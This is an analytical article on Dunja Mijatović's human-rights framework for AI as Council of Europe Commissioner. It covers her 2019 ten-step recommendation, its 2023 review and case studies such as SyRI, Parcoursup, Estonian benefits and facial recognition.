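# Dunja Mijatović's human-rights framework for artificial intelligence

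## Mijatović's career, the Commissioner's office and the first statements on AI

Dunja Mijatović, a media law specialist from Bosnia and Herzegovina, was the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights from April 2018 to March 2024. As Commissioner, she argued that European states' existing binding human-rights duties apply to artificial intelligence, whoever builds or runs the system. Her May 2019 recommendation, "Unboxing Artificial Intelligence", set out how states should meet those duties, and her May 2023 follow-up, "Human rights by design", reviewed their progress.

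### The office and the law behind it

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and much larger. It had 47 members until it expelled Russia in 2022. Every member has ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that covers private life, liberty and freedom of expression, among other rights. Someone who believes a state has violated the Convention can go to the national courts and, if that fails, apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The state must carry out the Court's judgments.

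The Commissioner cannot issue binding rulings. The resolution that created the post (Council of Europe, 1999) defines the Commissioner as a "non-judicial institution" and rules out individual complaints, so a person wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm cannot get a ruling from the Commissioner. The Commissioner may contact governments directly, identify shortcomings in their law and practice, support national ombudsmen, and issue recommendations, opinions and reports. States must facilitate the Commissioner's travel and supply information on request, but they have no duty to follow the advice. Much of the work consists of country visits, after which the Commissioner may send the government a report or a letter. According to the Council of Europe's description of the mandate, the Commissioner can also intervene as a third party before the Strasbourg Court, whose judges can issue binding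 rulings. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term, so criticising governments cannot harm a Commissioner's chances of re-election.

Because the Commissioner's office cannot compel anyone, it depends heavily on the law it invokes. Mijatović's AI work draws on a few concepts from the Convention, the most familiar of which is the test of necessity and proportionality. *Freedom of Expression on the Internet*, a 2011 study by the law professor Yaman Akdeniz for Mijatović's previous office, sets out how the Strasbourg Court applies this test to restrictions on speech. The state must show that the restriction is prescribed by law and serves a legitimate aim, such as national security or the prevention of crime. It must also show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers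 a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim. When Turkish authorities banned the future publication of whole newspapers, for example, the Court held that they should have considered milder steps, such as confiscating particular issues.

That test limits what a state may do. The Convention can also require a state to act. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, a duty to protect people from violations by others, including companies. Akdeniz applied the idea to private hotlines that compile lists of websites for internet providers to block. The state may have to ensure that the hotlines respect due process, even though it does not draw up the lists. Mijatović later reasoned similarly about companies that sell AI systems.

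Article 13 of the Convention adds the right to an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have a national authority examine a violation and put it right. This matters for automated decisions because a right of appeal is of little use to people who never learn that a machine made the decision, or on what grounds.

### From broadcasting to internet freedom

Mijatović worked in broadcasting regulation before she turned to AI. According to the European Forum Alpbach's profile *Dunja Mijatovic*, she dealt with programme standards and complaints at Bosnia's Independent Media Commission from 1998 to 2001, and was then Director of Broadcasting at the country's Communications Regulatory Agency until 2010. *Dunja Mijatović*, a biography from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), adds that she was one of the agency's founders. In March 2010 she became Representative on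 Freedom of the Media at the OSCE, a security body that then had 56 member states in Europe, Asia and North America. The Representative monitors the media in those states and gives early warning of violations.

One of the office's first large projects under Mijatović was the study by Akdeniz. The office sent all 56 governments a questionnaire of 20 questions and 101 sub-questions, and Akdeniz analysed data on 46 states. Seventeen had specific legal provisions on a right to internet access, while seven had general provisions that allowed them to restrict access. Where internet providers blocked websites under voluntary arrangements, almost nobody published the lists or the criteria. This secrecy seemed to matter, because leaked lists from several countries showed that most of the hotlines behind them had also blocked adult pornography, and some political content. Akdeniz concluded that states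 should block content only under a court order and where absolutely necessary, with public criteria and a way to appeal, and should give up "kill switch" plans for shutting down the internet in an emergency.

Akdeniz made these findings, but Mijatović adopted much of the message. At the launch, reported in the OSCE's *Internet blocking practices a concern, access is a human right* (2011), she said that internet access should count as a human right. She complained that many countries' laws did not recognise that freedom of expression applies equally online, and that terms such as "extremism" were vague enough to be used to ban speech that users might not think illegal.

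Surveillance became a larger theme after 2013. In May 2015 Mijatović and three counterparts from other international bodies declared that untargeted surveillance is "inherently disproportionate" (OSCE, 2015). In the same week she criticised a French surveillance bill as a threat to journalists' sources (OSCE, 2015), and in November she urged the British parliament to be cautious with its Investigatory Powers Bill (OSCE, 2015). She set out her position most fully a year later, in *Communiqué by the OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media* (Mijatović, 2016). She told governments to refrain from indiscriminate mass surveillance and to use targeted surveillance only when strictly necessary, with a judge's authorisation and independent control. She also opposed "backdoors", deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read encrypted messages. She argued that analysis of metadata, the record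 of who contacted whom and when, can reveal a journalist's sources even if nobody reads the conversation.

Mijatović also asked states to do more on a third subject, the online abuse of women journalists, who were receiving rape and death threats. In a February 2016 press release from the OSCE (2016), she called this abuse "a clear and present threat" to journalism and free expression. The OSCE's *Expert meeting on online abuse of female journalists* (2015) reports that participants at a meeting she hosted in September 2015 agreed that the existing human-rights framework should govern the problem. In line with this, she recommended that states use existing laws and train their police, and she also made recommendations to media organisations and social media platforms, as the International Press Institute summarised in *OSCE RFoM releases recommendations for countering online abuse of female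 journalists*.

Mijatović's method carried over into her AI work more than her topics did. She treated the internet, and later AI, as a new setting for old rights, and in both periods she objected to hidden criteria and to decisions that people cannot challenge. The most direct link is the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda*, issued in March 2017 by four international free-expression offices, including the Representative's. It expressed concern about platforms that remove content with algorithms and respect neither transparency nor minimum due process. Almost the same concern appeared again in 2018.

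Mijatović's first AI statements leave out other themes from her OSCE work, including encryption, internet shutdowns, a right to internet access and the abuse of women in journalism. She continued to address that abuse separately and spoke at a 2019 conference on it, as Digital Watch noted in *Online violence against female journalists increases* (2019). At the OSCE she mostly urged governments to refrain from controlling speech, whereas on AI she mostly urged them to intervene. Her main concern about AI was discrimination by automated systems, which had little place in her OSCE positions. Her 2018 comment cited none of the OSCE texts, so calling the AI framework a product of that earlier work would overstate the connection.

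Mijatović took office as Commissioner on 1 April 2018. The Parliamentary Assembly later elected Michael O'Flaherty to succeed her, as Agence Europe reported in *Irishman Michael O'Flaherty to be Council of Europe's new Commissioner*. Since leaving office, she has spoken publicly on Bosnian politics, most recently in a podcast that Slobodna Bosna covered in *31 godinu nakon Dejtona, stiže brutalna dijagnoza* (2026). Her known statements on AI all date from her years as Commissioner.

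### The comment of July 2018

Mijatović published the first of those statements on 3 July 2018, three months into her mandate. It was a Council of Europe Human Rights Comment, a short public position, titled *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. The news and opinion site openDemocracy published a nearly identical article the same day, *In the era of artificial intelligence* (2018). The article lacks the comment's passages on criminal justice and on her plans for the mandate. Its wording is also slightly firmer, with a heading about what governments and companies "should" do where the comment has "can".

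Mijatović began by writing that machine learning "may only be neutral in appearance, if at all". The appearance of neutrality is part of the danger, because people are less likely to question a biased decision when it comes from a calculation and looks objective. She cited software used in decisions on healthcare and disability benefits that had wrongly excluded people entitled to them, but did not name the system or the country.

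Mijatović gave two explanations for bias in AI systems and did not separate them. One is that designers put their own prejudices into a system, knowingly or not, which is why she worried about the lack of diversity among them. The other is that the data reflect an unequal society, and a system that learns from them reproduces the inequality or makes it worse. A more diverse team may catch the first kind of bias but will not by itself change the second, because the record of past decisions stays the same. Her best-known example, a finding that Google was more likely to show advertisements for highly paid jobs to men than to women, shows an unequal result but not which explanation is right. That result may be enough for a lawyer to raise a question of discrimination, but an engineer who has to fix the system still needs to find the cause.

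On privacy, Mijatović wrote that apps and social media platforms gather personal data with or without people's knowledge, and that companies can use it to profile users and predict their behaviour. She also wrote that people disclose facts about their health, politics and family life without knowing who will use them or for what purpose.

The passage on freedom of expression is closest to her OSCE work. Facebook and YouTube had begun to filter violent extremist material automatically. Mijatović welcomed the aim, but objected that nobody outside the companies knew what criteria they used to judge a video clearly illegal, so the same filter could suppress lawful speech. She had similar concerns about filters that check uploads for copyright infringement, which the European Union was then debating. She added freedom of assembly because facial recognition allows governments to watch people permanently.

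Mijatović's recommendations to states started from existing standards. She cited the Strasbourg Court's case law on private life and unlawful surveillance, including the duty to provide an effective remedy, and the Council of Europe's data-protection convention, which states had modernised that year. For companies, she relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and on Council of Europe recommendations. These texts do not bind companies as the European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so she made the state responsible for ensuring that companies uphold human-rights standards. She also asked for more transparency in algorithmic decisions, public education in "AI literacy", and better-equipped national human rights structures (ombudsman offices, equality bodies and national human rights institutions).

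The comment nevertheless ends with a call for "strict regulations", which seems slightly at odds with the claim that the standards already exist. The two are consistent if the Convention is read as the source of the duty and national regulation as the means of carrying it out. A positive obligation to protect people from a company's AI system does not specify what the company must test, publish or keep on file, so more detailed rules are needed. In July 2018 Mijatović had not yet said what those rules should contain.

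### Helsinki, February 2019

Mijatović addressed AI in a speech at a ministerial conference in Helsinki, held on 26 and 27 February 2019, which the Council of Europe published as *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2019). Her central point was that someone harmed by a state actor can take the state to court, but "I cannot sue an algorithm for harming me". She warned that technological development without limits could uproot a system of human-rights protection that had taken 70 years to build.

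The contrast is too sharp if taken literally. A police baton cannot be sued either, but courts still hold the police responsible for how officers use it. When a public authority uses an algorithm to help make a decision, the authority can still be sued. This was true in both of the cases she described, an Estonian reform of disability benefits and the French university admissions platform Parcoursup. Her point is stronger when applied to proof. Mijatović said that these systems operate with little or no transparency about how they are designed, how they work and how they may change over time. A claimant who cannot find out why a system produced a result will struggle to show that the result was discriminatory, or to say whether the fault lay with the authority, the supplier or the data. Claims against private companies face a further obstacle, because the Strasbourg Court hears complaints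 only against states. The claimant must then argue that the state failed in its positive obligation to protect them.

Mijatović said the existing human-rights framework must apply to both public bodies and the private sector. Since states have to respect, protect and fulfil human rights, she said, they must ensure that companies that design, develop or use AI do not violate them. She wanted governments to press companies to assess how their systems affect human rights. She also asked for stronger independent oversight, and for states to act whenever an infringement occurs.

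She closed by saying that "injecting ethics" into the deployment of AI systems is not enough. She did not argue the point at length, but ethical principles lack the legal force of the Convention. A company that departs from its own principles may lose some reputation. If a state fails in a Convention duty, it can lose a case and the victim can obtain redress. Still, in the same speech she praised the Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in the courts as one of several "important building blocks".

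Mijatović also told the ministers that she would publish a document in the coming months to help member states deal with AI. She published it on 14 May 2019 as a recommendation with ten areas of action. In the accompanying press release, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), her office described the human-rights framework behind the recommendation as "universal, binding and actionable".

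## The ten steps of 2019 and the 2023 review of them

The 2019 recommendation sets out ten steps for national governments, adding the detail missing from Mijatović's 2018 comment. The lawyers Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully helped her with both the recommendation and its follow-up, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Human rights by design* (2023).

### The human rights impact assessment

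Mijatović put the human rights impact assessment first. She wanted each state to write the procedure into law for its public authorities, much as European states already require data protection assessments.

The authority starts with a self-assessment. If it does not yet have the system, it must do this before buying or developing it, while the plan is still easy to drop. It examines the model and the system's purpose and context, including how officials will enter data and read the results, because a sound model can still do harm if staff treat a risk score as proof of fraud.

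An independent oversight body or an outside auditor with the right expertise then reviews the system. Mijatović also suggested involving national human rights structures. The authority publishes the findings and repeats the assessment at each new phase of the system's life. Repetition matters because a system that treated people fairly in testing may not do so after retraining, or once a different group of people starts to apply.

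If the assessment reveals a real risk to human rights, the authority must set out how it will prevent or reduce that risk. If the system is already in use, the authority must suspend it until those safeguards are in place. If nobody can meaningfully reduce the risk, no public authority may use the system. Officials must act without waiting for proof that someone has been harmed, although Mijatović did not define how large a risk must be to count as real.

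The last rule is that a public authority should not buy from a vendor whose insistence on confidentiality or trade secrecy would block the assessment or its publication. The rule works only if the authority can buy elsewhere, and by 2023 Mijatović was warning that dependence on large platforms could hinder enforcement.

### The other nine steps

Three of the remaining steps concern what people know about AI. States should consult the public at least when an authority buys or assesses an AI system. They should also promote "AI literacy" among officials, judges, police and the general public. The step on transparency is much stricter, requiring authorities to tell people when an AI system has significantly informed a decision about them and ruling out any system too complex for human review.

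Another three steps deal with who answers for a violation. States should make companies carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm their business may do and acting to prevent it. Independent oversight bodies should be able to investigate, handle complaints and intervene. On remedies, Mijatović insisted that responsibility must always lie with a natural or legal person, even if no human ordered the act. There would then always be someone to sue, which addresses her complaint in Helsinki that she could not sue an algorithm.

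The other steps cover particular rights. The toughest demand on equality is that policing systems be independently audited before use and banned if they discriminate. On privacy, Mijatović allowed sensitive data, such as genetic or biometric data, to be processed only with safeguards in law. The step on expression, assembly and work is looser. Under it, states should prevent technology monopolies from restricting the flow of information and track the jobs that AI creates and destroys.

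The text places lighter duties on companies than on public authorities. Public authorities must carry out an impact assessment, which includes outside review and a duty to suspend, while companies need only carry out due diligence. The introduction applies the public standard to private AI only if the developer intends it for public bodies. A welfare office that scores applicants would therefore have to publish an assessment, but a bank that used the same software to score borrowers would not. This is hard to reconcile with Mijatović's argument that human rights must apply no matter who builds or runs a system. It is easier to defend legally, since states have some freedom in how they meet their positive obligation to protect people from companies.

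The ban on unreviewable systems raises a harder problem, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. When it added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, in which the one is carried.

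If human review means tracing the mechanism behind each decision, the ban would have excluded every large language model from public decisions in 2025. On a weaker reading, people must be able to test the system's inputs, results and errors, and an official must be able to decide the case afresh on lawful grounds. Many systems could meet that standard. Mijatović seems to have moved towards this reading in the 2023 follow-up, where she compared AI with cars and financial markets, which states regulate although few people understand them in detail. She added that even when a process is opaque, states must base decisions on lawful criteria and keep them open to review. On this reading, a model's own explanation cannot serve as the official reasons for a decision, because it may not describe how the decision was made.

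### What Mijatović found in 2023

For the follow-up, Mijatović drew on national laws, policies and court cases, and on an exchange of views in March 2023 with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures. She quoted some of them without naming them. She did not score countries or check each of the 46 states against each step, so the review is better evidence of the kinds of problems that existed than of how common they were. The participants also had an interest in the outcome, and the final recommendations give their institutions a larger role almost throughout.

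Mijatović identified three obstacles. The first was a piecemeal approach, in which states regulated one sector or one right at a time and relied almost entirely on data protection law to control companies. Data protection authorities can impose fines, but that law does not cover systems that harm people without processing personal data, such as a model that uses district statistics to decide which clinics to close. Of the 46 member states, 21 had national action plans on business and human rights, and few of those dealt explicitly with AI. A 2022 study by Sweden's Gender Equality Authority found that Swedish public bodies knew about discrimination risks but did not systematically include them in their risk analyses.

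The second obstacle was secrecy. Trade secrets kept information even from courts and regulators, and no state appeared to have consulted the public on buying or using a particular AI system. The third was the passivity of public authorities, which reacted to what companies built and missed chances to use AI themselves to expose prejudice or find the people most in need. Many governments also seemed to be waiting for new EU and Council of Europe rules. Mijatović replied that states' existing duties still applied during the negotiations.

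Her new demands would strengthen enforcement of the original steps. She wanted courts, regulators and national human rights structures to be able to compel disclosure, including of datasets and source code, and to impose moratoriums, delete datasets and destroy systems produced through unlawful data processing. The power to destroy a system matters because deleting the data does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The 2019 steps gave the duty to suspend a system to the authority running it, which may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

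Mijatović also wanted states to consider collective redress, since one system can affect thousands of people in the same way. She wanted them to extend the reversed burden of proof in discrimination complaints to cases involving AI, so that the organisation using the system would have to show that it had not discriminated. That reversal addresses the problem of proof she had raised in Helsinki.

### Why expected errors matter

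In a new transparency demand, Mijatović asked authorities to disclose how many false positives (people wrongly flagged) and false negatives (people wrongly missed) they expect from a system. An invented example shows why these numbers matter more than a general claim of accuracy. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud. A tool that catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 900 fraudsters and 4,950 innocent people.

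| Illustration | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commit fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Do not commit fraud | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The authority could truthfully say that the tool classifies about 95% of claimants correctly, but only 900 of the 5,850 people it flags, or about 15%, are guilty. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them puts many innocent people on the list. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% would still leave 990 innocent people on the list, more than the 900 guilty ones.

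Whether the tool is lawful also depends on what happens after it flags a claimant. The 4,950 mistakes may be tolerable if a flag only leads an official to read the file, but they are much harder to justify as proportionate if it stops the payment. To calculate these figures, the authority also needs a sound estimate of the fraud rate, which means checking a random sample of claimants as well as those the tool flags.

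Public disclosure is of limited use to people who do not know that a tool flagged them. The Dutch interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a letter from June 2026, summarises a limited study of public bodies that use automated risk selection. The bodies said that an employee always handles the file before any decision. They also said that their decisions do not mention the role of risk selection, although some were working to change this.

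### The Dutch and British examples

Mijatović's main example of progress was the Netherlands. She wrote that in 2022 it became the first member state to require public institutions to carry out and publish human rights impact assessments when they use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Her source was *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), a motion in which those two members of parliament asked the government to make the assessments mandatory and to require publication "where possible". Parliament adopted it on 5 April 2022, according to a page she also cited, *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022), from the European civil-society organisation ECNL. Such a motion is a request to the government and does not create a legal duty for public bodies.

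Later documents confirm that no such duty followed. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) proposed another motion for mandatory assessments, this time for new high-risk algorithms in central government, and noted that public bodies still made little use of the assessment tool. In December 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (the interior ministry) told the Dutch Senate in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that central government had agreed in 2022 to assess new high-risk AI systems, but that the ministry only "recommends" the standard tool and encourages publication. It promised to tell the Senate by the end of 2026 whether it would make assessments more binding. Mijatović had therefore presented a request, backed by a narrower internal agreement, as a general rule in force.

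Her claim about the United Kingdom has a similar flaw. She wrote that the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, adopted in November 2021, obliged the public sector to give more information about algorithms that support decisions. But the government launched the standard as a voluntary pilot. It did not announce that it would require government departments to use the standard until February 2024, in its response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

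The Dutch error is more serious because the Netherlands was Mijatović's only example of a state that had made the full assessment mandatory. Her review therefore contains no confirmed case of a state turning the first of the ten steps into law.

A study for the Dutch interior ministry (Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt, 2026) examined ten assessments that public bodies had completed. Four answered most questions fully and with reasons, while six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. Organisations still tended to answer from their own point of view, and too rarely from that of the people a system might affect. The sample is small and may favour the organisations most confident in their work, because the ministry invited dozens and only five supplied documents. The researchers checked whether the answers fitted the questions, not whether they were true. Even so, a legal duty to complete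 a form would not guarantee a useful assessment, which supports Mijatović's demand for outside review.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act is the closest binding equivalent to Mijatović's first step. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems, and applies mainly to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. Before using such a system, they must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm those people may suffer. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

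This duty does not yet apply, because the EU postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU made the change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

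The Omnibus also lets organisations refer to a data protection assessment, or copy the relevant parts, where it already covers some of what the assessment requires. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire that allows for this. The Dutch interior ministry was still waiting for the questionnaire in June 2026, according to an annex to its letter, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*. Reuse saves work, and Blijden and colleagues found the privacy assessments they received more consistent in quality than the human rights ones. But reuse could also strengthen the habit Mijatović criticised of treating data protection as a stand-in for human rights in general.

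The civil-society organisation ECNL objected in *AI Omnibus* that the delay postpones protection, and warned that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the rules start. Raposo (2026) made the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Even when Article 27 applies, it will be narrower than what Mijatović proposed. Its required contents include no outside review and no duty to give up a system whose risks nobody can reduce. It will also leave out the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU.

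### Human rights law and ethics codes

Between 2019 and 2023, governments took many steps on AI that Mijatović thought relied too much on ethics and too little on human rights law. Finland set up an AI ethics committee, France a pilot committee on digital ethics, and Malta a certificate for "ethically aligned" AI. In the 2023 follow-up, she accepted that ethics has a place in governing AI but argued that relying on it weakens legal accountability. She had made a similar point in Helsinki. In 2023 she added that human rights law has established tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, which both companies and public bodies can use to weigh a person's rights against other interests.

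Mijatović conceded that human rights law may not protect every ethical value that AI affects. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha examined the wider criticism that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract to govern AI. She argued that these objections do not justify abandoning a human rights-based approach, but that it will fall short unless states turn rights into concrete rules and strengthen enforcement.

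The strongest criticism is probably that the framework is too abstract. In the benefit example, a court applying the proportionality test must weigh the harm to 4,950 innocent people against the value of catching 900 fraudsters, but the test does not set a limit on how many mistakes are acceptable. An ethics code would not set one either, but a court can demand the evidence, reach a decision and order a remedy.

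The Dutch evaluation suggests that ethics is more useful inside an organisation than Mijatović's criticism might imply. All the organisations Blijden and colleagues studied started an ethical discussion through the assessment, even where the written answers were poor, and they reported that such discussions had been rare or absent before. Staff can ask whether to automate a task at all, even when the law would allow it. But when the form is incomplete, an outside reviewer has little to check and a claimant has little to use in court.

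## Automated public decisions, facial recognition and spyware

### Disability benefits in Estonia

In July 2016 the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund began to assess how far people with long-term health problems could still work. The old system had measured how much capacity they had lost. At the start of that year 97,459 people were drawing an incapacity pension, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *State's activity upon preparing for the work ability reform* (2017). The government hoped to help more of them find jobs.

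Mijatović visited Estonia in June 2018. Her report on the visit, published that September (Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, 2018), gave one paragraph to what NGOs had told her about a reform in which machines and algorithms automatically re-evaluated people's incapacity levels. Some disabled people, including older people, had reportedly lost benefits because the e-health platform held incomplete data and there were too few in-person interviews. Mijatović urged the authorities to investigate the errors and prevent them from happening again.

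This evidence is thin because Mijatović did not say how many people lost money, which agency ran the software, or whether it learned from data or applied fixed rules. Other accounts show that people took part in at least some of the assessments. ERR News' *Work ability reform* describes a committee that reviewed doctors' paperwork, and the auditors found that the Fund had to ask health care providers for more information in almost half of all cases. The automatic step may therefore have covered only some claimants or only part of the process. The Government of Estonia (2018) sent Mijatović a list of corrections to her report, including one as minor as a minister's title, but did not mention the re-evaluation, so its response neither confirms nor refutes the NGOs' account. ERR News also reported that more than a hundred people had been left without income for a time. Delays caused this, so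 the figure does not measure the harm done by the software.

There is much better evidence that the data were poor. In February 2017, sixteen months before Mijatović's visit, Estonia's National Audit Office reported that the health information system lacked some of the data needed for the assessments and that the rest was of poor quality. A gap in a medical record may mean only that a doctor did not enter anything. If software treats the gap as a sign of good health, people with the least complete records lose most, and without an interview nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

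Mijatović published her ten steps a year after the visit, so Estonia could not have followed them. Her 2019 definition of an AI system included software that applies fixed rules. Two of the steps could have caught the fault before anyone lost a payment. A human rights impact assessment would have had to examine the health data, whose flaws the state's auditors had already described. Public consultation would have put the plan to disability organisations, which know how patchy their members' records are. The steps on transparency and remedies would have helped claimants only after the decision.

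Estonian law now contains some of the missing safeguards, mostly because of court rulings. In *Töövõime hindamine* (2026), a letter to a dissatisfied claimant, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice acknowledged that the health data can still be incomplete. If the data conflict with the claimant's account and more information is needed, the Fund must ask the doctors for it. It must also give reasons, and recheck the records if its expert rates the person's limitations as milder than the person does. The Chancellor cited Supreme Court judgments from 2019, 2022 and 2023, one of which established that people being reassessed need not visit every possible specialist to prove they are still ill.

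These rules place the burden of a missing record on the Fund, as the 2018 claimants needed, but they apply case by case and do not require anyone to test a system before its launch. In November 2024, the *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems*, from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office, counted more than 140 uses of AI in the public sector. The office and its partners had not yet written their impact assessment checklist for such systems.

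### University admissions in France

Mijatović's French example was about secrecy. Since 2018, French school-leavers have applied to higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup, which passes their applications to individual courses. The courses rank the candidates, some using their own "local algorithms". Opposition politicians and a group of associations and unions complained to the Defender of Rights, the national ombudsman and equality body, then headed by Jacques Toubon.

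Mijatović told the Helsinki conference that the Defender had issued two decisions in January 2019, but the first dates from 21 December 2018. Défenseur des droits' *Décision n° 2018-323* (2018) concerns disabled applicants, who had lost the special arrangements that some education authorities offered under the previous system. The second, Défenseur des droits (2019), dates from 18 January and concerns the platform as a whole. Its five recommendations included publishing how courses process applications, harmonising the quotas for scholarship holders and studying where applicants with vocational and technological diplomas end up, as reported in AEF Info's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019).

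Mijatović drew attention to two criteria that the Defender considered potentially discriminatory: the applicant's place of residence and school of origin. A course may have a defensible reason to consider the school, since some schools mark more generously than others, but the school also reveals a good deal about a family's income and neighbourhood. Applicants need to know how much weight the course gave to the school, and why, to tell whether it corrected for lenient marking or penalised them for where they grew up.

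In *Manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, the member of parliament Pinel cited a Court of Auditors finding that 20% of the most oversubscribed non-selective courses still used applicants' school of origin in 2019. In April 2020, France's Constitutional Council ruled that institutions must publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms. Mijatović's framework would also require an assessment before the round begins and notice to each applicant whose result an algorithm had significantly influenced.

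### Two Dutch welfare cases

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. At the request of public bodies, the social affairs ministry could combine data about the residents of a chosen area, including their work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model flagged people as worth investigating. The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt.

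On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and could not be applied. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it, but they objected to the lack of safeguards. The legislation was "insufficiently transparent and controllable", as quoted in The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, and it did not require the authorities to tell people that the model had flagged them.

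The court was more cautious about discrimination and did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or a migrant background, particularly as the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk, because it had kept the model secret.

In describing the judgment in the 2023 follow-up, Mijatović wrote that the court had referred to the law's discriminatory effects, and that certain groups had received mistaken repayment demands that ruined families. The court made no such finding about repayments. The description fits the childcare benefits scandal, a separate case involving a different authority, and Mijatović seems to have merged the two. On the next page, she mentions the scandal by name, in connection with a €2.75 million fine that the Dutch data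 protection authority imposed on the Tax Administration in 2021 for using a discriminatory algorithm.

In the childcare case, the Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their allowances back, often tens of thousands of euros per family. A risk model selected applications for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

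The framework would have worked differently in each of these cases. With SyRI the main fault was secrecy, which a published impact assessment would have addressed directly. The remedy also worked fairly well, because a group of civil-society organisations had the legislation set aside without having to find a claimant whom the model had wrongly flagged.

In the childcare case, an independent audit should have caught the nationality indicator, but that would have changed only which parents were checked. The ruinous repayments came from a rule that officials applied after the check, which made parents repay the whole allowance if they could not prove payment of a small personal contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so parents could appeal for years without getting an effective remedy. Mijatović's impact assessment covers how officials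 use a system's output, so a thorough one might have exposed this danger, which an assessment of the software alone would have missed.

### Facial recognition and predictive policing

In 2019 Mijatović asked states to regulate facial recognition strictly, with clear legal limits on its use and public transparency. She did not ask for a ban. Her demand that policing systems be independently audited for discrimination covers predictive tools, which forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

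Such an audit is difficult. If the police have patrolled one district more heavily than others, they will have recorded more offences there, and software trained on those records will direct them back to it. The new patrols then produce new records that seem to confirm the forecast. An auditor who compares forecasts with recorded crime may therefore find a biased tool accurate. Detecting the bias requires evidence that does not depend on where the police patrol, such as surveys of victims. Mijatović's text does not specify what an audit should contain.

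In September 2021, the UN human rights office took a stricter position on facial recognition than Mijatović had in 2019. Its report on privacy in the digital age called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until authorities could show that they complied with privacy standards and that the systems had no significant problems of accuracy or discrimination. Both positions would eventually allow use, but Mijatović's text does not say whether police must stop using facial recognition while parliament writes the law.

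In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on the case of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near cameras that South Wales Police used to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court held that the police had acted unlawfully because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check. Their position is close to Mijatović's rule that authorities should not buy systems they cannot assess.

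The court did, however, reject Bridges's argument that the interference with his privacy was disproportionate, because the system deleted the data of people who did not match the watchlist almost immediately. Mijatović's summary in the follow-up leaves this out. The ruling supports her demand for precise law and proper assessments, but it gives little support to the view that live facial recognition is disproportionate in itself.

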